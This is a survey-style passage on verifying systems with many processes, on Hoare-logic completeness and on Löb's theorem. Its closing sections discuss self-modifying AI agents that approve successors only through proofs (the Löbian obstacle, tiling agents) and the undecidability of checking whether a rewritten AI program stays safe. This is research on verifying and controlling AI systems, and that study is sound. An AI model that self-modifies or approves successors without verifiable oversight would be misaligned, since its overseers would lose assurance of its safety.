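The argument needs two assumptions. First, the specification must not count steps, because the token takes more steps to cross a longer stretch of the ring. This rules out the temporal operator "in the next step". Second, every process that receives the token must eventually pass it on, because otherwise one process could block the ring.

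For specifications about k processes, the same reasoning gives the cutoff of 2k that Aminof and colleagues state for rings. In a network where every process can pass the token to every other, one extra process can replace all those the specification doesn't mention, so the cutoff is k + 1. The cutoff for star-shaped networks is also k + 1.

Checking every size up to the cutoff proves the property for all n, because the cutoff theorem covers the larger sizes. A ring of four processes, each running a ten-state program, has at most 10,000 combined states, which a model checker can search almost instantly. An Alloy search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove the property for larger sizes, because the small scope hypothesis is only an expectation that most mistakes show up in small cases.

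Every recipe trivially has a cutoff, namely the smallest size that fails, or 1 if none does. If M is the record-holding five-state busy beaver, the Apt–Kozen recipe first fails at size 47,176,870. A cutoff is useful only if we can compute it without already knowing whether any size fails, which isn't always possible. Aminof and colleagues proved that valueless-token systems have cutoffs for any sequence of graphs, once we fix the number of processes in the specification and how deeply it nests "on every path" and "on some path". But for some sequences of graphs, no algorithm can compute these cutoffs for all specifications.

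### Processes that can only be counted

The threads in many multithreaded programs, like molecules in a solution, have no identifying numbers and no fixed neighbours. It matters only how many threads are in each state. If a program has the states q1 to qk, we can describe a configuration of any number of copies by k natural numbers, which count the copies in each state.

In *Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes*, German and Sistla studied processes that meet in pairs, so that two of them change state together. When all processes are identical and start in the same state, checking takes only polynomial time. This is because if one process can reach a state, then in a sufficiently large system any number of processes can reach it, since further copies can make the same moves. An algorithm therefore only needs the set of states that some process can reach. It starts with the initial state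 and repeatedly adds every state that a process can enter from a state in the set, either alone or by meeting another process whose state is also in the set. It stops when there is nothing left to add, after at most k − 1 additions if each process has k states.

This also shows that such a system can't guarantee mutual exclusion, because if one process can ever print, then in a large enough system two can print at once. At least one process has to start out different from the others, as the first token holder does.

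German and Sistla also allowed one control process among the identical ones. The exact number of processes then matters, because the controller can count them, for example by communicating with exactly three. Their algorithm for this case checks temporal properties of a single process and takes double exponential time. They show how to modify the system so that the algorithm can also check mutual exclusion.

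### Searching backwards from the violation

A more general method works backwards from the unsafe configurations. Suppose each process is waiting, holding the token or done, and (w, h, d) gives the number of processes in each state. When a holder meets a waiting process, the holder passes it the token and is done. Because of a bug, a process that is done becomes a holder again when it meets a waiting process, which keeps waiting. A system of n processes starts with one holder, in (n − 1, 1, 0).

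A configuration is unsafe if h is at least 2, so the unsafe configurations are (0, 2, 0) and everything at least as large in each position. The algorithm computes which configurations can reach this set in one step, then which can reach the enlarged set, and so on. It stores only the smallest ones:

| Round | New smallest configurations (w, h, d) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2) |
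| 3 | (2, 0, 1) |
| 4 | none |

The search is complete. The starting configuration (n − 1, 1, 0) is at least as large as (2, 1, 0) when n ≥ 3, and it is never as large as any of the others. So systems with one or two processes are safe, and all larger ones can reach a violation.

Storing only the smallest configurations works because additional processes never prevent a step. If a configuration can reach a violation, so can the same configuration with more processes. The search always ends because every infinite sequence of such number lists contains a list that is at least as large, in each position, as an earlier one. The algorithm therefore can't keep finding new smallest configurations forever. An order with this property is called a well-quasi-order. Systems are called well-structured if their configurations have such an order and larger configurations can imitate smaller ones.

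In 1999 Esparza, Alain Finkel and Richard Mayr used this method to show that safety is also decidable when processes broadcast messages to all the others. Additional processes also change state when they receive a message, but they only add to the resulting configuration, so they can't undo the violation. Esparza concludes that anonymous processes need identities to gain the full power of a Turing machine.

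Decidable problems can still require enormous amounts of computation. The table shows the computational complexity of determining whether some number of processes can reach an unsafe state, as given in Esparza's survey. A leader is a process that differs from the others at the start.

| Communication | Who is certain to receive a value | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between neighbours in a row | the chosen neighbour | undecidable |
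| Broadcast | every process | decidable, but not in primitive recursive time |
| Shared variable with a lock | at least one process | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Meetings in pairs, with a leader | one process | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Meetings in pairs, no leader | one process | polynomial time |
| Shared variable without a lock, with leaders | nobody | NP-complete |
| Shared variable without a lock, no leader | nobody | polynomial time |

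EXPSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory exponential in the size of the input. The primitive recursive functions include 2^n and a tower of n exponents, and the time needed to check systems with broadcasts grows faster than any primitive recursive function. Without a lock, a process can overwrite a value before any process reads it, or any number of processes may read it, so the processes cannot count. This makes them less powerful and much easier to check.

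Timing also affects how hard verification is. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems*, Emerson and Namjoshi considered a control process and identical user processes that all move in every step. Each move may depend on whether some user process is in a given state, but not on how many are. For properties of the control process, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as is reachability for a single circuit. Their algorithm records the control process's state and which user states are occupied. It must also reject cycles that would use up processes in some state, because no finite system can repeat such cycles forever. They used the method to check a protocol that controls access to a shared bus.

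### Small changes that make the problem undecidable

Even when the token carries no value, verification can be undecidable if processes can choose directions. Aminof and colleagues showed this for two-way rings in which processes choose both where to send the token and from which side to accept it, even if the specification mentions only one process at a time. The side from which the token arrives can convey information, much as a value does. Emerson and Kahlon found cutoffs for two-way rings with additional restrictions and applied their results to leader election protocols.

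Verification can also be decidable with either of two features alone but undecidable with both. In some protocols, a process may move only if some other process is in a given state. If the program has k states, these systems have a cutoff of k + 2, according to Bloem and colleagues. In others, a process may move only if all the others are in certain states, as when a writer locks a file only while nobody else has it locked. Under some restrictions, these have a cutoff of 2k + 1. Protocols that use both kinds of condition can simulate two-counter machines, so verification is undecidable for them.

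Whether a system can be verified for every number of processes depends on the specification as well as the system. If processes communicate by broadcast, an algorithm can decide whether a process ever enters a bad state, but no algorithm can decide whether a process enters a good state infinitely often. German and Sistla proved that for systems with one control process and identical user processes, the problem becomes undecidable if formulas may use "for all processes" and "there is a process".

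Processes that store data from an infinite domain, such as arbitrary customer numbers, are another difficult case. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026) shows that reachability becomes decidable again if there is only one shared register, or if each process has only one register of its own.

Variables that hold the number of another process can also make verification undecidable. In *Abduction of trap invariants in parameterized systems*, Esparza, Raskin and Welzel (2021) generate invariants for small systems and generalise them to all sizes. Each invariant is a claim that at least one of certain conditions on single processes always holds, such as "some process holds the token". If each variable has a fixed finite range, an algorithm can decide whether the invariants imply the specification for every n. This question is undecidable if a process checks the others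 one after another and must store which one comes next. Automatic theorem provers still found proofs for several standard mutual exclusion algorithms.

In *On the verification of livelock-freedom and self-stabilization on parameterized rings* (2019), Alex Klinkhamer and Ali Ebnenasir looked for a practical test for livelock, in which processes keep changing state without ever reaching an acceptable configuration. They studied one-way rings, where each process reads its predecessor's value and can't act twice in a row unless that value changes. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program on such rings, whether a ring of some size has a livelock.

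*Practical Livelock Analysis in Parameterized Unidirectional Rings* (Farahat, 2026) proposes a polynomial-time test for livelock. The test builds a graph of pairs of steps that neighbouring processes could take together and repeatedly removes pairs that cannot be part of a livelock. If no pairs remain, rings of every size are free of livelock. If any remain, a second search looks for an actual livelock and may end without an answer. The first test can't be complete, because a complete test would decide an undecidable problem, although the preprint describes it as sound and complete.

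Farahat also reports a conclusive answer for all 4,349 programs tested, including one derived from a set of 14 tiles that can cover the plane but never in a repeating pattern. For that program, however, part of the graph remains and more than 5,000 candidate cycles fail to produce a livelock. The published algorithm returns "inconclusive" in that case.

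## Which programming languages have a complete program logic?

A program logic derives a guarantee for a whole program from guarantees for its parts. It works on the program's text, whereas model checkers explore a system's states and model finders search through structures. Whether such a logic can derive every true guarantee depends on the programming language. For languages with certain common combinations of features, no such logic can, even if every variable can hold only 0 or 1.

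### Proving a loop correct

A Hoare triple {P} S {Q} consists of a program S and two conditions on its variables, a precondition P and a postcondition Q. The triple is true if, whenever S starts in a state that satisfies P and halts, the final state satisfies Q. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave rules for deriving triples about a very simple language with assignments and loops. His example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r:

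r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := q + 1)

All variables are natural numbers. For x = 17 and y = 5, the values develop like this:

| Passes through the loop | r | q | r + y·q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

The last column never changes, which suggests the invariant x = r + y·q. The proof uses four rules:

- Assignment: if P is true with the expression t in place of x, then P is true after x := t.
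- Sequence: from {P} S1 {R} and {R} S2 {Q}, derive {P} S1; S2 {Q}.
- Loop: from {P and B} S {P}, derive {P} while B do S {P and not B}.
- Consequence: in any derived triple, we may replace the precondition by a condition that implies it, and the postcondition by one that follows from it.

After the first two assignments, the invariant x = r + y·q is true because x = x + y·0. One pass changes r + y·q into (r − y) + y·(q + 1), which is the same number, so the loop preserves the invariant. The loop ends only when y ≤ r is false. The rules therefore give the postcondition "x = r + y·q and r < y", which is what division with remainder means. Most of this is routine once somebody has found the invariant.

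If y = 0, the loop never ends, but the triple is still true, since it only restricts runs that halt. Cousot (1990), in *Methods and Logics for Proving Programs*, notes that `{true} while true do skip {Q}` is true for every Q, where `skip` does nothing. Proving that a program halts takes a further argument. If y > 0, r shrinks with every pass and cannot fall below 0. In a 1949 talk, Turing suggested looking for such a shrinking quantity, according to Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*.

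No state satisfies the condition "false", so the triple {true} S {false} is true exactly when S never halts, whatever values its variables have at the start.

### Granting all truths about the data

Hoare's rules alone cannot derive even {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}. The assignment rule reduces it to 0 ≠ 1, which is a fact about numbers, and the rules only cover programs. Adding a proof system for arithmetic makes this example derivable, but no such system derives all truths about the natural numbers. Every sound program logic for the natural numbers is therefore incomplete, whatever rules it has for programs.

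In the 1970s Stephen Cook proposed separating the two problems by letting the logic use any true statement about the data without proof. The question is then whether the logic can derive every true triple.

The logic must also be able to express the conditions its proofs need. Winskel's *Completeness of the Hoare rules* illustrates this with the rule for sequences. To derive {P} S1; S2 {Q}, we need an intermediate condition R that is true after S1 and guarantees Q after S2. Cook therefore requires the data to be expressive, meaning that for every program S and precondition P, some first-order formula describes exactly the states in which S can halt after starting in a state that satisfies P.

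The natural numbers with addition and multiplication are expressive. They are not expressive with addition alone, because a loop can multiply by adding repeatedly, but no first-order formula that uses only addition defines multiplication. Finite domains are always expressive. If every value has a name, for instance, a formula can list the possible combinations of values.

A program logic is relatively complete if, given the oracle, it derives every true triple over every expressive domain. Cook proved that Hoare's logic has this property for while programs, which consist of assignments, sequences, if-statements and while loops. The difficult part is to show that a suitable invariant always exists. Suppose {P} while B do S {Q} is true, and let R be the condition "if the loop starts here and halts, then Q is true at the end". R has all the properties we need:

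1. P implies R, because the triple is true.
2. If R and B are true, R is still true after S, because the loop then continues the same run.
3. If R is true and B is false, the loop halts at once, so Q is true.

Expressiveness guarantees that a formula for R exists. It doesn't give anyone a practical way to find a useful one.

Gerald Gorelick, a student of Cook's, extended the result to recursive procedures, which are named pieces of code that can call themselves. He showed that one triple for each procedure is enough if it describes how the final values of all relevant variables depend on the initial ones. Most later systems for procedures that receive the values of expressions required a separate proof for each call. *Reasoning about call-by-value* (Apt and de Boer, 2019) gives a relatively complete system in which one proof about a general call covers all the others.

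Rules for proving termination are easy to get wrong. Apt and Olderog describe a proof system for recursive procedures that Apt had called sound in 1981 without giving a proof. In 1990 it was found that the system could be used to prove that a procedure p always halts, even though p does nothing but call itself twice. The fix was to restrict how other rules may treat the variable that counts recursion depth.

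### Why some languages have no complete logic

Clarke (1977), in *Programming Language Constructs for Which It Is Impossible to Obtain Good Hoare-like Axiom Systems*, proved that no program logic is both sound and relatively complete for a language with these five features:

1. Procedures can receive other procedures as parameters.
2. Procedures can call themselves.
3. Scope is static, so a name in a procedure refers to the variable that was visible where the programmer declared the procedure.
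4. Procedures can use global variables, which are declared outside them.
5. Procedures can contain declarations of further procedures.

The alternative to static scope is dynamic scope, where a name refers to the most recently declared variable that is still active. Suppose x is 1, a procedure g copies x into z, and an inner block declares a new x with the value 2 before calling g. Then z becomes 1 under static scope and 2 under dynamic scope. Algol 60 and Pascal, two influential languages of the time, have all five features.

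Clarke's proof starts from the triples {true} S {false}. If a sound and relatively complete logic existed, it could be applied to a domain with just the values 0 and 1. This domain is expressive because it is finite, and no oracle is needed because every first-order statement about it is decidable. A machine could therefore check proofs in the logic and list every program S for which {true} S {false} has a proof. By soundness and completeness, these would be exactly the programs that never halt.

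A machine can also list the programs that halt on at least one input, and we could use both lists to decide whether any given program ever halts. So if a language has a sound and relatively complete logic, halting must be decidable for its programs over every finite domain. We still have to show that the five features make halting undecidable.

### Unbounded memory from two values

A while program over a finite domain is a finite-state system, so its halting is decidable.

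Recursion changes this, because each call creates its own copies of the procedure's local variables and keeps them until it returns. Any number of calls can be waiting at once, but an ordinary recursive program can read only the newest copies and must discard those to reach older ones. Its memory is therefore a stack, and halting is decidable for finite-state machines with one stack.

Passing procedures as parameters lets a program access values deep in the stack without removing anything above them. Clarke used this to simulate a queue machine, which has finitely many registers and a queue of unlimited length. The machine can add a value at the rear of the queue, remove one from the front, and jump to another instruction if two registers are equal. Halting is undecidable for such machines.

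The simulation uses a recursive procedure, sim. Each active call of sim stores one queue entry in a local variable, top, and contains a local procedure, up, that can read and change top.

- To add an entry, the current call stores it in top and calls sim again, passing its own up as a parameter.
- To remove the front entry, the current call runs the up it received. If the entry there has the mark for the front of the queue, up returns it. Otherwise, up runs the one that its own call of sim received, and so on back through the chain.

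Suppose calls 1, 2 and 3 store the entries 1, 0 and 1, and call 4 is running. To remove the front entry, call 4 runs the procedure `up` from call 3, which runs the `up` from call 2, which runs the `up` from call 1. The `up` from call 1 returns the value 1. As these procedures return, the `up` from call 2 marks call 2's entry, 0, as the new front. Call 1 remains in memory, so the chain of calls only grows.

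The simulation depends on static scope, because each `up` must refer to the `top` of the call that created it. Under dynamic scope, a name would refer to the newest copy instead. A global variable stores the current line of the queue machine's program so all calls can use it.

A program with finite data types can therefore still have infinitely many states. Each variable in the simulation has finitely many possible values, but the number of variables can grow without limit. A fixed amount of memory would cap that number and make halting decidable again, but the rules of a program logic describe the language without such a cap. The same distinction matters for an agent loop, in which a program repeatedly calls a finite language model and may store ever more text.

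Clarke's other example uses coroutines, which are two routines that take turns, each continuing where it last stopped. If both can call recursive procedures, even ones without parameters, the program has two stacks. One stack can hold the tape to the left of a Turing machine's head and the other the tape to the right, so moving the head moves a symbol from one stack to the other. Halting is therefore undecidable over a finite domain, and no relatively complete logic exists for these programs. Coroutines without recursion do have a relatively complete logic.

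### Changes that restore completeness

Removing or changing any one of the five features makes a relatively complete logic possible, although some of the proofs came much later than Clarke's theorem. The table follows Apt and Olderog's account and assumes that no procedure can receive itself as a parameter.

| Change to the language | Proof of relative completeness |
|---|---|
| No procedures as parameters | Olderog, 1981 |
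| No recursion | Olderog, 1981 |
| Dynamic scope instead of static | Clarke, in his original work |
| No global variables | German, Clarke and Halpern, 1989 |
| No procedures declared inside others | Olderog, 1981 |

Dynamic scope helps because a program can make only finitely many different procedure calls, even if it makes each of them infinitely often. A proof can deal with these calls one by one. Clarke's original version also required different names to refer to different variables during a call.

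The case without global variables took the longest to settle. Clarke had argued that such programs could be rewritten without nested procedures. In 1980 Hans Langmaack and Ernst-Rüdiger Olderog found that this was wrong, because they can produce patterns of calls that programs without nested procedures cannot. Langmaack then proved that halting over finite domains is decidable for programs without global variables, so Clarke's incompleteness argument didn't rule out a complete logic for them. The logic, published in 1989 in a paper of over 90 pages, encodes procedure declarations as data.

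Another option is to keep all five features and use a stronger language for the conditions. *A Good Hoare Axiom System for an ALGOL-like Language* (Halpern, 1983) does this with conditions that can describe the effects of procedures not yet specified. Its system is sound and complete relative to the truths of this stronger language. This doesn't contradict Clarke's result, which assumed first-order conditions. But the stronger language must be able to express "S never halts", so the oracle now has to decide the same questions that made the first-order logic fail. Halpern's rules follow the structure of the program, which makes them useful for reasoning even though no machine can supply all the facts they may need.

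### Is decidable halting enough?

Clarke showed that a language can have a complete logic only if halting is decidable for its programs over finite domains. Lipton (1977), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Hoare Logics*, proved a converse for languages he called acceptable. Roughly, these are languages that allow the usual ways of combining programs and whose programs an algorithm can follow step by step using simple tests on the data. Almost all Algol-like languages qualify.

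*On Relative Completeness of Programming Logics* (Grabowski, 1983) states Lipton's conditions precisely. The language must be acceptable and deterministic. The data must be expressive, and a machine must be able to compute with them. The preconditions and postconditions may not contain quantifiers. Under these conditions, if halting is decidable over every finite domain, a machine can list all the true triples, given access to the true statements about the data and a description of the data.

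Clarke, German and Halpern (1983), in *Effective Axiomatizations of Hoare Logics*, extended this to conditions with quantifiers and to claims that a program halts. For languages with recursion, they also found a single procedure that works for all expressive domains in which every element has a name. The procedure needs only the true statements about the data, so it is more like a program logic, whose rules don't change with the domain. Grabowski showed that the elements don't need names when halting isn't part of the claim.

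His proof explains why finite domains determine whether a language has a complete logic. If each program has a limit on how many different values it can use in a run, it behaves much as it would over a finite domain, where halting is decidable by assumption. If some program has no such limit and the data are expressive, formulas can define the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. A formula can then encode whole runs as numbers, and the oracle can decide statements about them. Over a finite domain, the oracle provides too little information to do this.

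These converses provide an algorithm that lists or decides true triples with the help of an oracle, but not rules that anyone would use to verify a program. *The Characterization Problem for Hoare Logics* (Clarke, 1984) points out that the resulting proof system is not syntax-directed. Unlike Hoare's, its proofs do not follow the structure of the program. Clarke therefore regarded the characterization problem as unsolved.

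Olderog came closer to a solution for languages with procedures like Pascal's. He considered subsets of such a language that are closed under certain program changes, such as adding global variables. For these subsets, a particular syntax-directed logic is relatively complete exactly when halting is decidable over finite domains. Both hold exactly when the tree of possible procedure calls contains only finitely many different patterns of subtrees.

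### Invariants that no algorithm can check

The language of while programs has a relatively complete logic, but its proofs can require undecidable loop invariants. In *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants*, Blass and Gurevich (2001) constructed a program S with one loop and three variables, x, y and z, which hold natural numbers. Besides tests and assignments, S uses only the operations "add 1", "double" and "halve, rounding down". If all three variables start at 0, S never halts, so the triple {x = y = z = 0} S {false} is true. But the triple can be proved only with an undecidable invariant, which means that no algorithm can tell, for all values of x, y and z, whether they satisfy the invariant.

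An invariant for this triple must be true of every state the loop reaches from the start. It must also be false of every state from which the loop would halt, because otherwise it would still be true when the loop halts, and no state satisfies the postcondition "false". Blass and Gurevich built the loop so that no decidable condition separates these two sets of states.

They started from two sets of sentences that no algorithm can separate: those that a standard system of axioms for arithmetic proves and those that it refutes. They note that they could equally have used the two sets in Trakhtenbrot's 1953 theorem, which are the sentences true in all structures and the sentences with a finite counterexample. They then built a Turing machine that works through all the sentences of one set when started on an empty tape, and halts when started on any sentence of the other.

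The loop simulates this machine. The variable x holds the machine's state, y holds the tape up to and including the head, and z holds the rest, with both parts of the tape read as binary numbers. To move the head left, the program halves y, dropping any remainder, and doubles z, adding 1 to z if the digit the head leaves is 1.

Cook's theorem still applies if the conditions may also use addition and multiplication. A formula can then describe all the reachable states, and Hoare's logic can derive the triple with the oracle's help. A machine can list these states, but no machine can decide whether any given state is reachable. A verification tool that considers only decidable invariants will therefore never prove that this program runs forever. Finite-state systems don't have this problem, because their reachable states form a decidable invariant.

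Algorithms can find the invariants of some simple loops. *Strong Invariants Are Hard* (2023) reviews results on loops with no branches and only linear assignments. An algorithm can compute the strongest invariant of such a loop that consists of polynomial equations, and this invariant implies all others of that kind. Hoare's division loop belongs to this class if we ignore its exit test, so an algorithm can find x = r + y·q. For general loops, computing all polynomial invariants is undecidable, according to *Algebraic and Algorithmic Methods for Computing Polynomial Loop Invariants* (2024). Limiting the degree of the polynomials keeps the search manageable but may miss the invariant that a proof needs.

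## Can a system prove guarantees about itself?

None of the systems in the previous sections relied on proofs to decide what to do. Now suppose the software controlling a token network may replace itself with a new version only after proving that version is safe. If the new version also searches for proofs before it acts, the old one has to reason about how reliable those proofs are, and Löb's theorem limits what it can conclude.

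### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic, such as ZFC, and write □p for "p has a proof in T". T can express □p by encoding proofs as numbers. Anyone who trusts T will accept "if □p, then p" for every sentence p. But in 1955 Martin Löb proved:

If T proves "if □p, then p", then T proves p.

So T can prove "if □p, then p" only for sentences p that it proves anyway. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture in number theory. If T could prove the seemingly harmless claim "if T proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis is false.

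If p is 0 = 1, then "if □p, then p" means that T has no proof of 0 = 1, and thus that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

The proof uses three facts about T:

- If T proves p, then T proves □p, because it can check the proof line by line.
- T proves that if □(if p, then q) and □p, then □q, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of q.
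- T proves that if □p, then □□p. This is the first fact, which T can prove in general.

It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself, which we can construct much as a program can obtain its own text. T proves that L is equivalent to "if □L, then p". Assume that T proves "if □p, then p". T can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose □L. Since L is equivalent to "if □L, then p", we also have □(if □L, then p).
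2. By the third fact, □□L.
3. By the second fact, steps 1 and 2 give □p.
4. By the assumption, p.
5. We have derived p from □L, so "if □L, then p" is true without any supposition. This is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
6. By the first fact, T proves □L, and with step 5 it proves p.

Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question of whether a sentence H equivalent to □H has a proof. It does, because T proves "if □H, then H".

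### Successors that act on proofs

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". An agent here is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Tiling agents approve successors that work the same way they do, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

Suppose controller A sends a command to the token network only after finding a proof in T that the command is safe, which means that it leaves at most one holder. A considers handing over to B, a faster program that follows the same rule. From B's code, A can prove that B sends a command c only if □(c is safe). To conclude that B's commands really are safe, A also needs:

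for every command c, if □(c is safe), then c is safe.

T cannot prove this if even one command is unsafe. Let d be the command that gives p2 a token while p1 keeps its own. T can prove that d is unsafe. If T also proved the general statement, it could prove that "d is safe" has no proof in T. An inconsistent system proves everything, so T would have proved its own consistency, which is impossible. A therefore can't approve B, although B follows the same rule as A. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

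A can still approve many other successors. If B tested each command by counting the resulting holders, A could prove in the usual way that the test is correct. The obstacle arises only when B's actions depend on proofs that A has not seen. This is the interesting case for self-improvement because an agent can't work out in advance everything a more capable successor will do.

The simplest remedy is to give B a weaker proof system. Suppose A uses T plus the axiom "T is consistent", and B uses T. A can then trust any proof by B that a given system never reaches a bad state. If such a claim were false, the system would reach a bad state after some finite number of steps, and T could prove this by checking each step. T would then prove both the claim and its negation, which A's extra axiom rules out. However, B can only approve successors that use a proof system weaker than T. If the designers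 start with ZFC and add 100 consistency axioms, each stating that the system built so far is consistent, agents can hand over to a successor 100 times.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss an infinite chain of systems T0, T1, T2, .... The extra axiom of Tn is roughly "if ZFC has no contradiction of length n or less, then T(n+1) is consistent". Each agent can check the condition for its own n by going through finitely many possible proofs, and can then approve the next agent. If ZFC is consistent, the chain never ends. But none of the agents can prove this, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

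Another remedy, due to Benja Fallenstein, weakens the goal. The agents only have to prove that the system will be safe for the next κ steps, where κ is an unspecified number. If B proves something about κ, A may conclude the same about κ − 1. B takes over one step later than A, so if the first step is safe, A needs only κ − 1 more safe steps. The agents can continue like this without weakening their proof system. An outside observer can replace κ by any number, but the agents never obtain a guarantee for all time.

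Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how agents that work with probabilities should judge their successors. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to such agents but did not show that they would approve similar successors. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This approach gives up some certainty, since an action with high expected utility may still turn out badly.

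### What T can prove about its own short proofs

Real programs only search for proofs up to some maximum length. Let Con(n) be the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) points out that if T is consistent, even a very weak system can prove Con(n) for any fixed n by checking all the proofs up to that length. However, this takes exponentially many steps.

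In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T has proofs of Con(n) whose length is polynomial in n. Pudlák proved that it does for a large class of systems, including Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the natural numbers) and ZF, and explains the result in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016).

The usual way to prove consistency is to show that every line of every proof is true, so 0 = 1 can never appear. This needs a definition of truth for all formulas, which T cannot express. But a proof with n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and T can define truth for those. T can then prove that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth. Most of the work is keeping these definitions and proofs short. For systems with finitely many axioms and a suitable rule for naming elements, Pudlák reduced the length of the consistency proof to a constant times n. Friedman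 had shown that such proofs need at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0.

*Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) adds that an algorithm can construct such proofs in polynomial time, and that even a weak system of arithmetic can prove that the construction works for every n. T can therefore prove "for every n, Con(n) has a proof in T". It still can't prove "for every n, Con(n)", because that statement expresses T's own consistency. The second statement would follow from the first if T could also prove that, for every n, Con(n) is true whenever it has a proof in T.

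These results help A as long as B has a fixed limit on proof length. Suppose B only accepts proofs of at most n symbols, and T can prove in at most m symbols that any given unsafe command is unsafe. If B ever sent an unsafe command, the two proofs together would give a contradiction only slightly longer than n + m symbols. A can rule out such a contradiction with a proof of polynomial length and then approve B.

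However, A's proof may be longer than the proofs B is allowed to use, so A may never find it if A has the same limit as B. For example, if each approval required a proof ten times as long as the successor's limit, a chain of agents that started with a limit of a billion symbols would be down to a thousand after six handovers.

A proof of Con(n) in T also gives a sceptic no reason to trust T, because T would prove Con(n) even if it were inconsistent. She would want a proof in a weaker system. Pudlák and others conjecture that such proofs can't have polynomial length if the weaker system is weak enough. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) notes that, if the conjecture holds, any proof we could show her would only rule out contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. It might not convince her that searching for longer ones is pointless.

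The same difficulty affects an agent that wants a successor with a stronger proof system. Pudlák conjectures that T has no proofs of length polynomial in n that T plus "T is consistent" is free of contradictions up to length n. Proving this conjecture would be extremely hard, since it would imply P ≠ NP. But Pudlák also reports an unpublished result by Pavel Hrubeš that, for suitable systems T, there are true sentences that T cannot prove, yet T has polynomial-length proofs that adding such a sentence produces no contradiction up to length n.

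### Löb's theorem for bounded proofs

A might try to approve B for every possible limit at once, with a single proof. Critch showed that Löb's theorem also applies to proofs of limited length. Write □[k] p for "p has a proof in T with at most k characters". Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Then:

If T proves "for every k, if □[f(k)] p(k), then p(k)", there is a number K such that T proves "for every k > K, p(k)".

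How fast f must grow depends on how much longer T's proof that a given proof exists is than the given proof itself. Critch expects it to be longer only by a constant factor in practical theorem provers. In that case it is enough for f to grow faster than every multiple of log k, so f(k) = k is sufficient.

The proof follows Löb's argument while keeping track of proof length in characters. The self-referring sentence L(k) is now equivalent to "if □[g(k)] L(k), then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. The first part of the argument gives a single proof, of fixed length, that L(k) holds for all sufficiently large k. A proof in T for one particular k needs only a few more lines containing that number, which takes about log k characters in binary. For large k the resulting proof is shorter than g(k) characters, so □[g(k)] L(k) is true, and p(k) follows.

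Let p(k) be the statement "command d is safe" for every k. If T could prove, in a single proof covering every k, that d is safe whenever T has a proof of p(k) of at most k characters, then T would prove that d is safe. But d is unsafe, and T can prove that too, so T would be inconsistent. A length limit therefore doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle altogether. A can approve B for a particular limit, and later for a larger one, but it can't give a single proof that B is safe for every limit.

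Löb's theorem can also help programs to cooperate. Critch considers the Prisoner's Dilemma played by two programs that can read each other's code. Each program chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

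When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. One might expect both searches to fail, since each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's cooperating first. Critch writes that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. To see why the programs cooperate, let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with its copy when the limit is k". T can prove from FairBot's code that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. By the bounded theorem, T therefore also proves p(k) for all large k.

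T can prove "if provable, then true" here because FairBot makes it true by acting on the proof. The programs can differ, as long as each cooperates when it finds such a proof. An earlier program by Moshe Tennenholtz cooperated only with exact copies of itself, so even a changed comment in the opponent's code would make it defect.

### Does a safe program stay safe after a rewrite?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers self-modification without asking what the system itself can prove. A rewriting rule is an algorithm that turns every program into another program. Whether a program is safe depends only on its behaviour, meaning which inputs it answers and what its answers are. The theorem makes three assumptions:

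- A program that never answers any input counts as unsafe.
- If two programs behave the same way, their rewritten versions also behave the same way.
- The rule is disruptive, which means that it turns at least one safe program, q, into an unsafe one. It also leaves a program that never answers unsafe.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rewrite changes it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe.

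The proof uses Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide a property that depends only on a program's behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. By the second assumption, whether the status survives depends only on the program's behaviour. The status survives for a program that never answers, but not for q, so no algorithm can decide whether it survives for any given program.

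The result also follows directly from the halting problem. Given a program x, build a new program that first runs x on its own text and, if x halts, behaves like q. If x halts, the new program's status changes under the rewrite. If x doesn't halt, the new program never returns an answer, so its status stays the same. An algorithm that always correctly decided whether the status changes would therefore solve the halting problem.

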